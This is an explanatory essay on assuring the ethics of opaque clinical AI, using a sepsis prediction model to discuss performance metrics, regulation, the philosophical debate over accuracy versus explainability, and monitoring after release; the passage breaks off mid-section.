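# Assuring the Ethics of Opaque Medical AI Before and After Deployment

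## What does it mean to assure the ethics of a clinical AI nobody can fully inspect?

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that takes in information about a patient, such as a scan or blood results, and returns something a clinician may act on, such as a diagnosis or a risk score. Developers usually build it by fitting a statistical model to the records of past patients rather than writing the rules by hand. The fitted model is often too large for anyone to trace how it gets from a patient's data to an answer. Such a model is called opaque because people can see its inputs and outputs but cannot work out the reasons for a given output.

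Hospitals nevertheless use these systems widely. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) estimates from a national survey that 71% of US non-federal acute care hospitals had predictive AI integrated with their electronic health records in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. The most common use was predicting how inpatients would fare.

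Medicine holds its tools to ethical standards. They should not injure patients or serve one group worse than another, and somebody should answer for their mistakes. Assurance means using evidence to justify confidence that a system meets a stated standard. Reading a paper checklist provides part of that evidence. An opaque system can't be read this way, so the evidence has to come from how people built and tested it or from how good its outputs prove to be in use.

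### A sepsis alert, from choice of target to update

Suppose a hospital uses an alert that warns of sepsis, an overwhelming reaction to infection that damages tissue and organs. *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*, a news brief from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reports that at least 1.7 million US adults develop sepsis each year and at least 350,000 die of it or with it in hospital. Early treatment saves lives, but the early signs, such as fever and a fast heart rate, are common in other illnesses. The alert's details below come from a real one, version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model, which the health-records company Epic Systems released in 2022.

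The developer first chooses what the model should predict. No single entry in a hospital record marks when sepsis starts, so someone has to construct a label, the recorded answer used to train or check a prediction. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, used a two-part rule. A patient has a suspected infection if clinicians ordered a body-fluid culture and gave the first of at least two antibiotic doses within a set window around that order. The patient has sepsis if a standard organ-failure score also worsened by two points or more between 48 hours before the suspected infection and 24 hours after it. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, used a shorter organ-failure score. Both teams call their rule Sepsis-3.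 Under either version, a patient whose infection nobody suspected is labeled as not having sepsis.

The developer next gathers old records and decides which measurements the model may use. Epic's first version used antibiotic orders as a predictor, and Wong and colleagues list this among the likely causes of its poor performance in outside tests. An antibiotic order usually means a clinician already suspects infection, so a warning that relies on it arrives late.

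In training, a program adjusts the model until its scores fit the labels. Version 2 is a gradient-boosted tree model, which is a large set of small decision trees added one after another, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. It uses 66 features drawn from 900 candidate variables. The developer then tests the model on patients whose records were not used in training.

The hospital makes many of the further choices involved in releasing the model. It can refit the model to its own past patients. It can also run a silent trial, scoring current patients without showing clinicians the scores, as the Tufts hospitals near Boston did in 2024. It also picks the threshold for alerts. In use, the model gives each patient a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and a score above the threshold prompts a clinician to consider treatment.

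When the developer updates the model, much of this has to be done again. Epic's second version is a different kind of model from the first. Wong and colleagues report that by August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 health care organisations still used the old one.

### Kinds of opacity

People call a system a black box for several reasons, and the remedies differ. The simplest reason is secrecy. Epic's model, for example, is proprietary, and the company could solve that part of the problem by publishing it.

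Some opacity would remain even after publication. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) takes two definitions of opacity from the computer scientist Anders Søgaard. One is training opacity, which exists when experts cannot tell by inspection how the training data produced the model's parameters, the internal numbers set during training. Learning algorithms are sensitive to tiny changes in the data, sometimes even to the order of the records. A developer could hand over every record used to train the sepsis alert and still be unable to explain why training produced these trees rather than others.

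Inference opacity exists when experts cannot say why a given input leads to a given output. Suppose the alert scores one patient 41 and another 12. Each decision tree in the model is easy to read, but the sum of all of them, over 66 features, is more than a person can hold in mind, so experts cannot say why the scores differ.

A system can also be opaque because it finds a pattern that current medical knowledge cannot explain. *Ethics of AI in Radiology* (Goisauf and Cano Abadía, 2022), a literature review, describes this problem, which Ferretti and colleagues call explanatory opacity. If the hour of a blood test turned out to raise the sepsis score, engineers might see exactly how, but doctors might still not know why the hour matters.

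Some software explains a model after the fact by approximating it from its record of inputs and outputs. The model remains partly opaque even with these explanations. Critics call them rationalisations. Hatherley and colleagues defend them as a help to clinicians, while accepting that they do not reproduce the model's actual workings.

### How much of this a regulator reviews

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews clinical AI that legally counts as a medical device. *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* (Price, 2026) reports that the FDA had authorised over 1,350 AI-enabled devices by 13 January 2026. *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) counts 1,614 on the FDA's list by September, including 1,230 in radiology.

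Many hospital tools are not on that list. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* page says the list is not comprehensive, since staff find entries mainly by looking for AI-related terms in public documents. More importantly, Congress has excluded several kinds of software from the definition of a device, including administrative software and some decision support for clinicians, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). To qualify for the decision-support exclusion, a tool must, among other things, let the clinician independently review the basis for its recommendation, so opacity can determine whether a tool needs federal review at all.

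The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) lists a sepsis alarm as an example of a medical device, partly because an urgent alarm leaves a clinician too little time to check its basis. But many AI sepsis tools have run without FDA review, as MedCity News reported in *How Bayesian Health's Sepsis AI Tool Is Decreasing Alerts & Saving Lives* (2026), and the first clearance for continuous AI monitoring of sepsis came only in spring 2026. Half of the hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024 had models they had built themselves. It is unclear how many hospital models are legally devices, and the trade publication MedTech Dive noted that an earlier study of the models in use did not show this.

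### What the performance figures measure

In the silent trial at Tufts, Tuttle and colleagues analysed 31,951 hospital stays, of which 1,049 involved sepsis by their label. With the threshold at 25, the model would have given advance warning in 650 of those 1,049 stays. Its sensitivity, the share of patients with the condition whom the system flags, was therefore 62%.

It also flagged 12.4% of the 30,902 stays without sepsis, or roughly 3,800. Only 14.5% of all alerts were true, which means about six false alarms for each true one. A lower threshold would catch more sepsis and raise more false alarms.

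The AUC (area under the curve) summarises a model's performance over all possible thresholds. It is the probability that the model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect ranking. The Tufts AUC was 0.86, which is compatible with six false alarms for every true one because AUC does not account for how rare sepsis is.

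AUC also depends on which scores are ranked. The 0.86 was calculated from one score per stay: the highest in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, and the highest of the whole stay for everyone else. When Tuttle and colleagues judged the same model's predictions for the same patients hour by hour, which is closer to how a nurse sees them, AUC fell to 0.62 and there were 24 false alarms for each true one.

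Calibration, which the AUC does not measure, is how closely predicted risks match the rates at which the outcome occurs. If a well-calibrated model gives a group of patients a 10% risk of sepsis, about 10 in 100 of them develop it. Suppose a model reports exactly double the true risk for everyone. Doubling the risks does not change the AUC, because the patients stay in the same order, but every risk a clinician reads is wrong.

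Hospitals cannot safely rely on one another's interpretation of Epic's sepsis score, which is not a probability. Wong and colleagues studied 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems, each using a locally refitted model. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. The threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. At those thresholds, a score of 30 would trigger an alert at Michigan but not at Emory.

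Performance figures can also become outdated because of drift, a change over time in patients, practice or data that can alter how a system performs even if its software stays the same. Price's example is the coronavirus pandemic of 2020, when models that predict sepsis became much worse because hospital patients no longer resembled those of a few months before. Statistical tests can detect drift, but only in things that somebody records.

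### What would count as meeting each commitment

Goisauf and Cano Abadía name respect, autonomy, beneficence (doing good) and justice as key values in medical ethics. Corfmat, Martineau and Régis (2025), in *High-reward, high-risk technologies?*, sort the issues that AI raises in health care into privacy, individual autonomy, bias, responsibility and liability, evaluation and oversight, and effects on work. For a sepsis alert, most of these issues become commitments that a hospital could meet or fail to meet, though the evidence differs considerably between them.

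The alert meets the commitment to avoid harm if patients do no worse with it than without it, counting missed sepsis, needless antibiotics and staff attention lost to false alarms. The alert's accuracy is only partial evidence of this. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and publications for every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025, and found three with an evaluation of outcomes such as death or readmission.

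Fairness also depends partly on results. One test is whether the alert makes errors at similar rates in different groups. At Tufts, sensitivity was 35% for patients under 34 and 67% for those over 69, so the model was much more likely to miss sepsis in the younger group. But it also wrongly flagged 32% of the older group's stays without sepsis, against less than 1% of the younger group's. To decide which group has the stronger complaint, somebody has to judge how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm. The younger group also had only 54 cases of sepsis, so its sensitivity estimate is imprecise.

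Other commitments concern how people made the system or how they use it. Consent to the use of data is the clearest case. The sepsis alert would have the same sensitivity if its developer had taken the records without permission, so an assessor has to check whether the patients agreed or a body with authority judged their agreement unnecessary, and on what grounds. The study by Wong and colleagues had approval from a review board at each site and a waiver of informed consent, on the ground that secondary research of this kind carries minimal risk. Someone who objects to the waiver has to dispute that reasoning.

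Privacy similarly depends on who can reach the records and whether anyone could re-identify patients in data stripped of their names. Corfmat and colleagues warn that building AI involves finding correlations across data sets, which can make re-identification possible. A hospital would look for evidence in access controls, contracts and attempts to break the anonymity.

Responsibility requires a person or body that must answer for the cases the alert misses and has the power to switch it off. In the survey by Chang and colleagues, 74% of hospitals using predictive AI said several entities were accountable for evaluating it. That might mean these entities carefully check each other's work, or that each assumes another is doing the evaluation.

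Patients also have an interest in reasons they can contest, but even the standard for meeting that interest is disputed. Some privacy laws give people a right to have a human review an automated decision, and Corfmat and colleagues point out that this review is difficult when the reviewer cannot follow the system's reasoning. Clinicians face the same difficulty. A doctor who thinks a patient is well and then sees an alert has no reasons for the alert to weigh against their own. Hatherley and colleagues, following Maya Krishnan, call this the reconciliation problem. Some people therefore want an explanation of each output. Others, including defenders of computational reliabilism, hold that good evidence of a system's reliability can justify relying on it without inspecting how it works.

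Results and process can't be fully separated. A developer's choice to train on too few young patients may show up years later as unequal error rates. Still, the distinction helps identify where to look for evidence. A hospital that compares the alert's outputs with what later happened to patients may learn whether it misses more sepsis in one group than in another. But that comparison won't show whether patients agreed to the use of their records, however long the hospital continues it. Which ethical commitments can people check from a system's outputs in use, and which must they secure earlier, through data, design, validation and governance?

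## Are reliable outputs enough to justify trust?

A doctor who sees a sepsis alert has to decide whether to believe it and then what to do about it. Philosophers call reasons for belief epistemic and moral reasons for action normative. Much of the debate about opaque medical AI is over whether evidence that a system is usually right can answer the epistemic question of whether to believe it, and how much of the normative question of what to do would remain unanswered.

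Starke and Ienca report in *Misplaced trust and distrust* that sceptics of the word "trust" think it a category error to speak of trusting a non-human agent, and that they worry about ethics washing, the use of ethical language as decoration. The main arguments still hold, since they are about when a person has good reason to believe a system's output and act on it.

### The case for accuracy before explanation

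In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that a medical AI system's accuracy matters more than whether anyone can explain it. London starts from the premise that doctors often know that a treatment works without knowing why. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism, and researchers still cannot explain why lithium steadies mood. London adds that when causal knowledge is this patchy, careful testing is more reliable than theory. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, on the theory that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until trials showed that the theory was false. Finally, London holds that choosing a less accurate system because it is easier to understand leads to missed diagnoses and needless tests.

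London concludes that regulators should limit each medical AI system to the tasks on which tests have shown it to be accurate, rather than require all systems to be explainable.

*Black-box assisted medical decisions* argues that physicians should avoid straightforward uses of black-box AI, but treats London's comparison with drugs as the best objection to its own view. It also considers a stronger version of the objection, in which an AI recommendation drawn from large data sets would be at least as reliable as one drawn from lithium's randomised trials. That claim is doubtful because a randomised trial assigns treatment by chance, which lets researchers attribute a difference in outcomes to the drug. Hospital records show what happened to patients whom doctors chose to treat, and a model trained on them can learn the effects of those choices.

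*Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026) describes a well-known case in which a neural network that predicted how dangerous pneumonia would be for each patient rated people with asthma as low risk. The rating was statistically accurate because hospitals typically sent these patients straight to intensive care, where fewer of them died. In London's view, the network correctly predicted who dies under the usual care, and the mistake would be to use it to decide who can safely go without that care. If London is right, a model can only be accurate at a particular task, and someone has to specify that task before testing starts.

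The analogy with drugs has other weaknesses. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) point out in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* that aspirin's mechanism stays constant, while many algorithms change as they receive new information, and that how aspirin works is a fact of nature, whereas how an algorithm works depends on people. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments, includes a rebuttal that people often apply the results of a drug trial to other settings, but a model's performance can drop severely in another hospital in the same city. Epic's sepsis score fits this pattern, since hospitals needed very different thresholds to catch the same share of cases.

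These differences weaken the analogy more than they weaken London's conclusion. If accuracy in one setting is a poor guide to accuracy in another, hospitals need to measure it in more places and more often. London asks for roughly that, with tests on several data sets that reflect the variety of real settings, a trial against usual care, and audits after release. Still, knowing something about how a model works can save time. Anyone who knew that Epic's first version relied on antibiotic orders could have predicted its late warnings before any hospital had collected data on them.

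For a more accurate system to benefit patients, clinicians also have to use it well. *The Ethical Implications of Using AI in Medicine* (2024), an editorial, summarises an argument by Joshua Hatherley, Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard that putting accuracy first could leave patients worse off, because clinicians might prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box. A trial comparing patients' outcomes under the two systems could test this claim.

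*"Just" accuracy?* raises an objection that no such trial could answer. It accepts that uncertainty pervades medical knowledge but holds that procedural fairness demands explainability when AI helps to allocate medical resources. A patient who loses an intensive-care bed to someone else may have a claim to know why, and being told that the system usually ranks people correctly doesn't meet that claim. London could concede this case, having argued only against a blanket requirement for explainability, but doing so would mean accepting that accuracy isn't always enough.

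### Computational reliabilism

London defends accuracy without giving a general theory of when a person should believe an opaque system. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) offer one, which they call computational reliabilism. They first argue that looking inside the system is not enough to justify believing it.

Suppose a second program explains the first, for example by highlighting the parts of a skin image that led it to report melanoma. The doctor now needs a reason to believe the explanation, because the second program may also be too complex to inspect and may have left out something that influenced the first program's result. Adding a third program to explain the second would raise the same problem.

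Mishra (2021), in *Transparent AI*, replies that Durán and Jongsma conflate different types of opacity and so underrate some ways of making a model transparent. The regress argument looks weaker when the explainer is a short list of rules that a person can read in full. Someone could also check a more complex explainer by altering the image and seeing whether the diagnosis changes as the explanation predicts. But that check would justify the explainer by its record of success, which is close to how Durán and Jongsma want to justify the original system.

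Their theory adapts reliabilism, the view in philosophy that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. They take its formal statement from earlier work by Durán and Nico Formanek on computer simulations. Let T mean that a system's next set of results is trustworthy. The claim is then:

P(T | the system is reliable) > P(T | the system is unreliable and its first results were right by luck)

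Even if a reliable system and a lucky one have identical records so far, a doctor should expect the reliable one to do better in future. The record is the same for both, so it can't be all the evidence. The claim that the reliable system is more likely to be right is also weak, because it leaves both probabilities unspecified. A reliable system might be right nearly always, or only somewhat more often than a lucky one.

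In 2026 Durán restated the dispute as two rival definitions of justified belief. On the transparency view, a person is justified in believing an output if and only if someone has shown, directly or indirectly, how the algorithm reached it, and the person has reasons to believe that it did so in that way. On the reliabilist view, a person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable algorithmic system generated it. Such a system produces outputs that are true, or scientifically valid, most of the time. To achieve this, people must have specified, coded, implemented and maintained it according to a range of reliability indicators.

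A reliability indicator is a method, metric, competence or practice that gives reason to think an algorithm reliable without looking inside it. The 2021 paper used four:

- verification and validation, which compare a system's results with known solutions and with experimental data
- robustness analysis, which checks whether a result is an artefact of the model
- the history of successful and failed implementations
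- expert knowledge

Durán now sorts indicators into three broader types, and one of the chapter's examples covers all three. Researchers used a system called BenevolentAI to search for existing drugs that might help against COVID-19. Its search method had a good record on this sort of data, which counts as technical performance. Its developers had built in accepted knowledge about genes, diseases and drugs, which belongs to the type Durán calls computer-based scientific practice. The system identified baricitinib, a drug for rheumatoid arthritis. Other researchers objected that the drug could weaken the body's defences against other viruses, especially in patients with poor immunity, and the team accepted limits on when to rely on the result. This exchange illustrates the third type, which Durán calls the social construction of reliability.

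Indicators can also count against a system. Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave patients overdoses of radiation because of faults in its software. Its makers had not tested the software enough, its error messages were cryptic, its operators were not trained to understand them, and it had no backup mechanism to guard against software failure. An assessor could have looked for each of these weaknesses before the machine treated anyone.

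### A face classifier with an impressive score

Durán uses a face classifier to show that accuracy establishes little without the other indicators. In 2016 Wu and Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs. About 1,120 were of people with no criminal convictions, and the rest were of people who had been convicted or were wanted for crimes. Using facial traits such as the distance between the eyes and the curve of the mouth, the network sorted the faces into criminal and non-criminal with an AUC of 0.954. Durán reads this as being right about 95% of the time, but an AUC measures only how well the network ranked the faces.

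Wu and Zhang checked whether the network had merely memorised its photographs. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, about the same as guessing. They also took account of lighting, camera angle and clothing. By the usual technical standards, the network had found a real pattern in the photographs. Durán argues that its output still did not justify believing that a given person was a criminal. Whether someone is a criminal depends on laws and on how people interpret social and psychological facts, and the network had no connection to any accepted theory of these.

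The example is a good argument against treating accuracy as sufficient for justified belief, but a less convincing one against transparency. Durán holds that justifying an output by the same internal functions that computed it is circular, but concedes in a footnote that an explanation tool might show that the network had ignored scientifically relevant features. The example most clearly shows a problem with the labels. Some of the people labeled criminal were wanted, not necessarily guilty, and testing the network on more photographs labeled the same way could have produced a similar score.

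### What reliabilism leaves unsettled

The phrase "most of the time" is harder to apply to a clinical system than it seems. In the silent trial at Tufts, the sepsis alert was correct for roughly 87% of hospital stays, counting both the sepsis it caught and the stays it correctly left alone. Yet only about one in seven of its alerts was correct. A program that never raised an alert would have been correct for about 97% of stays, because so few patients had sepsis.

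A doctor who sees one of these alerts can reasonably believe that the patient's risk of sepsis is more than four times the hospital average, but not that the patient has sepsis. The higher risk may be reason enough to take a closer look. A reliabilist therefore has to specify which belief a system's reliability supports, rather than say only that the alert is reliable.

Durán's definition also requires less than assurance does. It counts the doctor's belief as justified if the system is in fact reliable, even if neither the doctor nor the hospital has seen evidence of this. A hospital that must answer to its patients needs that evidence. The indicators could provide it, but Durán leaves open how to rank them, how much weight each deserves and what to do when they conflict.

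Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Response to our reviewers*, presented this openness as a strength. They wrote that some critics had mistaken reliabilism for a fixed, universal recipe, when people can add indicators and order them. They were willing, for instance, to add a measure of each output's uncertainty. But this flexibility means that two hospitals could examine the same indicators for the same alert and reach opposite conclusions without either misapplying the theory.

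The role of transparency was also unclear. Véliz and colleagues noticed that the 2021 paper says that reliabilism does not require transparency, but elsewhere calls transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that a black-box algorithm is reliable. In their reply, Durán and Jongsma call reliabilism a genuine alternative to transparency, and the 2026 definition has no transparency condition, so they seem to stand by the claim that reliabilism does not require it.

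A system can also stop being reliable without anyone noticing. Véliz and colleagues imagine a toxic factory that raises the rate of severe cancer in one postal district. An algorithm correctly learns to lean towards a serious diagnosis when a resident's scan is unclear. The factory later closes and the extra risk disappears, but the algorithm still leans the same way, and some patients have surgery for tumours that would never have harmed them. Véliz and colleagues argue that only randomised trials, not the markers of computational reliability, can reveal overtreatment like this.

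"Only" may be too strong, since a comparison with similar districts might also raise suspicion. A reliabilist could also add randomised trials to the list of indicators. But the example undermines one of the original four indicators, the history of successful implementations, because each unnecessary operation would count as a cancer caught and cured.

*Response: On misconceptions in the ethical assessment of medical AI* (2026) makes a related but harsher criticism, that the case for computational reliabilism is technically unsound. It objects that Durán and Jongsma treat AI and machine learning as monolithic and assume that an unexplained correlation makes a system epistemically opaque. The second objection rests on a real distinction, since a model can be easy to read even when nobody knows why one of its correlations holds.

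The reply recommends that ethicists concentrate on rigorous validation, transparent performance metrics, accountability and causal inference, which is the study of what an action changes rather than what merely accompanies it. Validation was already among the 2021 indicators, so the two sides are closer on that point than the tone suggests. Causal inference is a more substantial addition, because a sepsis score can predict deaths accurately even if the treatment it prompts saves no lives, and none of the four indicators clearly requires anyone to check whether the treatment works. Durán and Jongsma answered their critics in 2021 but do not appear to have answered this reply.

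### From believing an output to acting on it

Durán and Jongsma hold that justified belief in an output is necessary but not sufficient for acting on it, so even a fully reliable output would not settle what a doctor should do. Their example is an algorithm that predicts whether a premature baby will develop late-onset sepsis. If it predicts a raised risk, some doctors would give antibiotics at once. Others would wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects that they consider acceptable only once the infection is certain. Both groups are trying to put safety first, but treating at once risks giving antibiotics to babies who would have stayed well, while waiting risks an infection that could have been prevented.

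A perfect prediction would end this disagreement. With any realistic error rate, somebody has to weigh one harm against the other, and the algorithm's reliability does not determine how they should.

The claim that justified belief is necessary also needs qualifying, because doctors often act on possibilities they think unlikely. A sepsis alert that is probably false can still justify a quick examination, though it would be a poor reason for a risky treatment. The doctor needs a justified belief about how large the risk of sepsis is, and how large it must be to justify acting depends on the action.

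Véliz and colleagues accept that believing and acting need different justifications, but doubt that the two can be cleanly separated in medicine. A diagnostic algorithm may encode a judgement about what counts as a healthy or normal body. An algorithm that recommends chemotherapy may reflect assumptions about how much pain a longer life is worth. If the patient and doctor can't see those assumptions, they can't question them, which may undermine the patient's autonomy and informed consent.

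Durán and Jongsma had anticipated part of this objection in their 2021 paper. They consider a system that ranks treatments by how long patients live, and a patient who would rather minimise suffering. In their view, the lack of choice threatens the patient's autonomy, not the opacity. A system could offer several suitable treatments and explain the risks of each, and the patient could choose without knowing how the algorithm works. This is a good answer as long as the list includes the treatment the patient would want. If the developer left out palliative care, adding more ways to extend life would not help.

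In a reply to the paper, Andrea Ferrario proposes that developers publish their values as well as their results. Under this proposal, called design publicity, a developer discloses the system's goals and norms, how these became design requirements, how well the system performs, and how retraining affects its outputs. For a skin-cancer classifier, the disclosure would include which ethnic groups and lighting conditions the training images covered. A patient could then object to a goal the developer had chosen, but design publicity would help less with value judgements that the model learned from past doctors' decisions without the developer noticing.

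People may also believe a system more than the evidence warrants. Véliz and colleagues raise this danger, known as automation complacency, and suggest that transparency might give some protection. They leave open whether opaque systems make complacency worse.

In reply, Durán and Jongsma say that physicians are responsible for preventing harm as well as answering for it afterwards. They expect physicians to judge whether an output is reasonable, to understand the input data and its quality, and to notice when their own skills are declining, but not to be programmers. That is a lot to ask of someone facing an unexplained alert. An experienced doctor will spot an absurd output, but many harmful errors look plausible.

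### Should ethics shape the assessment itself?

Durán and Jongsma put epistemology first, so people establish whether an output deserves belief before they deliberate about what to do. Russo, Schliesser and Wagemans reject this order in *Connecting ethics and epistemology of AI* (2022). They propose shifting trust from a system's output to the process that produces it, and opening assessment to non-experts as well as experts. They argue that designers should consider values explicitly at every stage from design to use, in a form that everyone involved can inspect. They call this approach epistemology-cum-ethics to signal that both matter equally.

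According to a University of Amsterdam (2022) announcement of a talk by Russo, the framework draws on research into how people question experts' authority and on work about inductive risk. Inductive risk is the idea that how much evidence a person should demand before accepting a claim depends on how bad it would be to be wrong.

With the sepsis alert, for example, someone chooses the training label before there are any outputs to assess, and whoever sets the threshold has to weigh false alarms against missed cases. An assessor who looks only at the outputs may therefore accept both choices without examining them.

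However, a good process does not guarantee a good system. A team could consult patients at every stage and still produce an alert that misses most cases of sepsis. It is also hard to see how everyone involved could inspect a proprietary product such as Epic's unless the company gave them access.

Russo and colleagues' view is closer to reliabilism than it first appears, because Durán's indicators also cover how people design and maintain a system. But Durán looks to that process for reasons to think the outputs are true, whereas Russo and colleagues hold that attention to values is part of what makes the process worth trusting.

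Pozzi and Durán (2024), in *From ethics to epistemology and back again*, agree that ethics and epistemology belong together but want a tighter connection. They criticise what they call the informativeness account, on which findings about a system's evidence inform ethical judgements but those judgements never alter the assessment of the evidence. They argue that ethics should regulate that assessment, so that a moral fact about a case can change what a doctor ought to believe.

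Pozzi and Durán imagine a system that correctly diagnoses a patient's melanoma and recommends chemotherapy, with a sound explanation. Chemotherapy often causes anaemia, which may call for a blood transfusion, and this patient's values rule out transfusions. The doctor can still believe that chemotherapy is the best treatment biologically but, they argue, can no longer believe it is the best treatment for this patient. They want the system to take in the patient's values and produce a new recommendation, perhaps surgery.

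If the system cannot do this, the patient refuses the treatment and then receives the same recommendation again. Pozzi and Durán call this epistemic objectification, a term from the philosopher Miranda Fricker. The patient has become a mere source of data and cannot contribute what she knows.

A defender of the older view could reply that the patient's refusal does not weaken the evidence for the diagnosis or for the estimate of what chemotherapy would do to the tumour. It changes which treatment is best for her, but that was always partly a moral question. Durán and Jongsma's distinction already seems to cover the case, since the doctor can believe the output without acting on it.

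Whether that reply works depends on how much control the doctor has. Pozzi and Durán stipulate that the doctor cannot confirm, dispute or opt out of the system's recommendation. To show that this is realistic, they cite US software that scores patients' risk of opioid misuse. Doctors are expected to act on the scores without knowing how the software produces them, and some patients have lost their medication or their doctor as a result. The older view looks adequate when a doctor can ask about transfusions and arrange surgery. But it relies on someone deliberating, and nobody is left to do that when software has in effect taken over the decision. The system itself then needs some way to take account of what the patient wants.

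### When each view needs its evidence

None of these positions would allow a hospital to release an untested system and rely on monitoring its outputs. London puts the most weight on measured performance but asks for most of the measurement before clinical use, followed by audits to catch changes.

For Durán, assurance happens both before and after release. Developers can validate a system beforehand, but a history of successful use takes time to build, and a hospital that installs a new system has to rely on its record elsewhere. Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments, shows the risk of doing so. Durán reports that it succeeded in the United States, but that in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local clinicians' best diagnosis.

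A system's effects are easiest to test while it is new. A hospital introducing a sepsis alert can randomly assign wards to work with or without it. Once staff everywhere depend on the alert, they may be unwilling to give it up for a trial, and a fair comparison becomes difficult to find.

Russo and colleagues require evidence from even earlier, when designers choose what to predict and which errors to tolerate. A hospital can later ask the designers why they made those choices, but it can't go back and include the patients they failed to consult. Pozzi and Durán's requirement applies both before release and during use. Developers have to build a way for a patient's values to change the recommendation, and clinicians then have to ask each patient about those values.

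## How does monitoring after release work, and how fast does it detect harm?

Durán accepts an opaque system's history of successes and failures as one reason to believe it. A hospital builds that history for its own patients through output monitoring, which means tracking the predictions or text a system produces in use and comparing them with outcomes, expert judgement or the system's past behaviour.

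The technical case for monitoring after release is strong. It doesn't require seeing inside the model, so a hospital can monitor a proprietary system as well as one it built itself. The evidence comes from the hospital's own patients, which matters because performance varies so much between hospitals. Monitoring can also reveal a fault whose cause nobody foresaw. A new scanner, a change in referrals or a faulty software update could make a system miss more disease, and a count of missed cases would rise whatever the cause. With a proper statistical test, the hospital also knows in advance how often it will get a false alarm and how likely it is to detect a drop in performance of a given size.

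A hospital can't show that a system has got worse at detecting a disease until the system has assessed enough patients who have it. By then, the system will have missed the disease in some of them, and those missed cases are part of the evidence.

### From the log to the response

Monitoring starts with a log of the model's predictions. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) describes software that six Canadian sites have installed to run imaging AI. For each prediction, PACS-AI records the input, the output, the time, the model version and what the clinician did with the result. The team also found that the same model could give inconsistent results under different PyTorch libraries, which are common tools for building AI, because some of them process images differently. They now ship each model with ten benchmark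 exams so that a hospital can check that its installation reproduces the expected predictions.

Even a careful log can miss factors that affect an AI's results. According to *Acquisition state behaves as a structured, measurable variable governing lung-nodule AI* (2026), image noise and how the scanner reconstructs the image can both affect AI that looks for lung nodules without leaving any trace in the technical details stored with the scan.

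The hospital then tests whether the inputs have changed. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, divide drift into three kinds:

- covariate shift, in which the patients or measurements change but a given set of measurements still carries the same risk, as when a hospital starts to see older patients
- label shift, in which the condition becomes more or less common but looks the same in those who have it, as in a flu season
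- concept drift, in which the same measurements come to carry a different risk, as can happen when clinical practice changes

Comparing this month's inputs with last year's needs no labels, so a computer can do it daily. The comparison can catch covariate shift and sometimes label shift, but not pure concept drift, which leaves the distribution of inputs unchanged.

*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* reports a trial of this kind of test at two hospital trusts in the UK's National Health Service. Researchers ran past chest X-rays through two AI applications to simulate live use. Their monitoring software turned each image into a list of numbers and flagged images far from the usual pattern. It flagged few images, and most of those had quality problems that staff could fix.

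Detecting a change in inputs is useful, but it doesn't measure harm, because such a change may not reduce a system's accuracy, which can also fall for other reasons. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, which included X-rays from the emergence of COVID-19, found that performance alone was a poor proxy for data drift and that detecting drift depended heavily on sample size. Even the label-free tests therefore need a fair number of patients.

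Some researchers try to track performance more closely without waiting for labels. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) builds on a measure that combines several signals of change into one number. The measure followed a model's performance closely when researchers introduced drift artificially, but it may work less well on natural drift. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (2025) compares a system's answer on each head scan with those of a group of other models. Disagreement is a reason to check that scan again, but the comparison can't detect a mistake that all the models make.

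To measure performance directly, the hospital has to obtain labels, calculate figures such as sensitivity and compare them with a baseline. It should look at more than one figure, because calibration can deteriorate while the model still ranks patients about as well as before. This happened in one study cited in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of 18 studies by El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026). Averages over all patients can also hide poor performance in a subgroup. Kadoury and colleagues report that DeepRV, a model that grades the right side of the heart, had an AUC of 0.80 in internal testing. For patients having a severe heart attack caused by a blocked right coronary artery, they list an AUC of 0.55, barely better than chance.

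Finally, someone has to decide how bad a figure must be to raise an alarm and how to respond. On PACS-AI, a model that breaches the limits for a subgroup goes back to a silent trial, and if the problem persists, the hospital returns to an earlier version. The right response is often simpler than retraining. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring at the Mayo Clinic, which has released 17 algorithms into its radiology practice. El Arab and colleagues report that fixes there included changing the rules that send scans to a model.

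### Tests with stated error rates

Dolin and colleagues object that hospitals do much of this monitoring by hand, at irregular intervals and only in reaction to problems. They want each check to be a hypothesis test, with error rates the hospital chooses beforehand.

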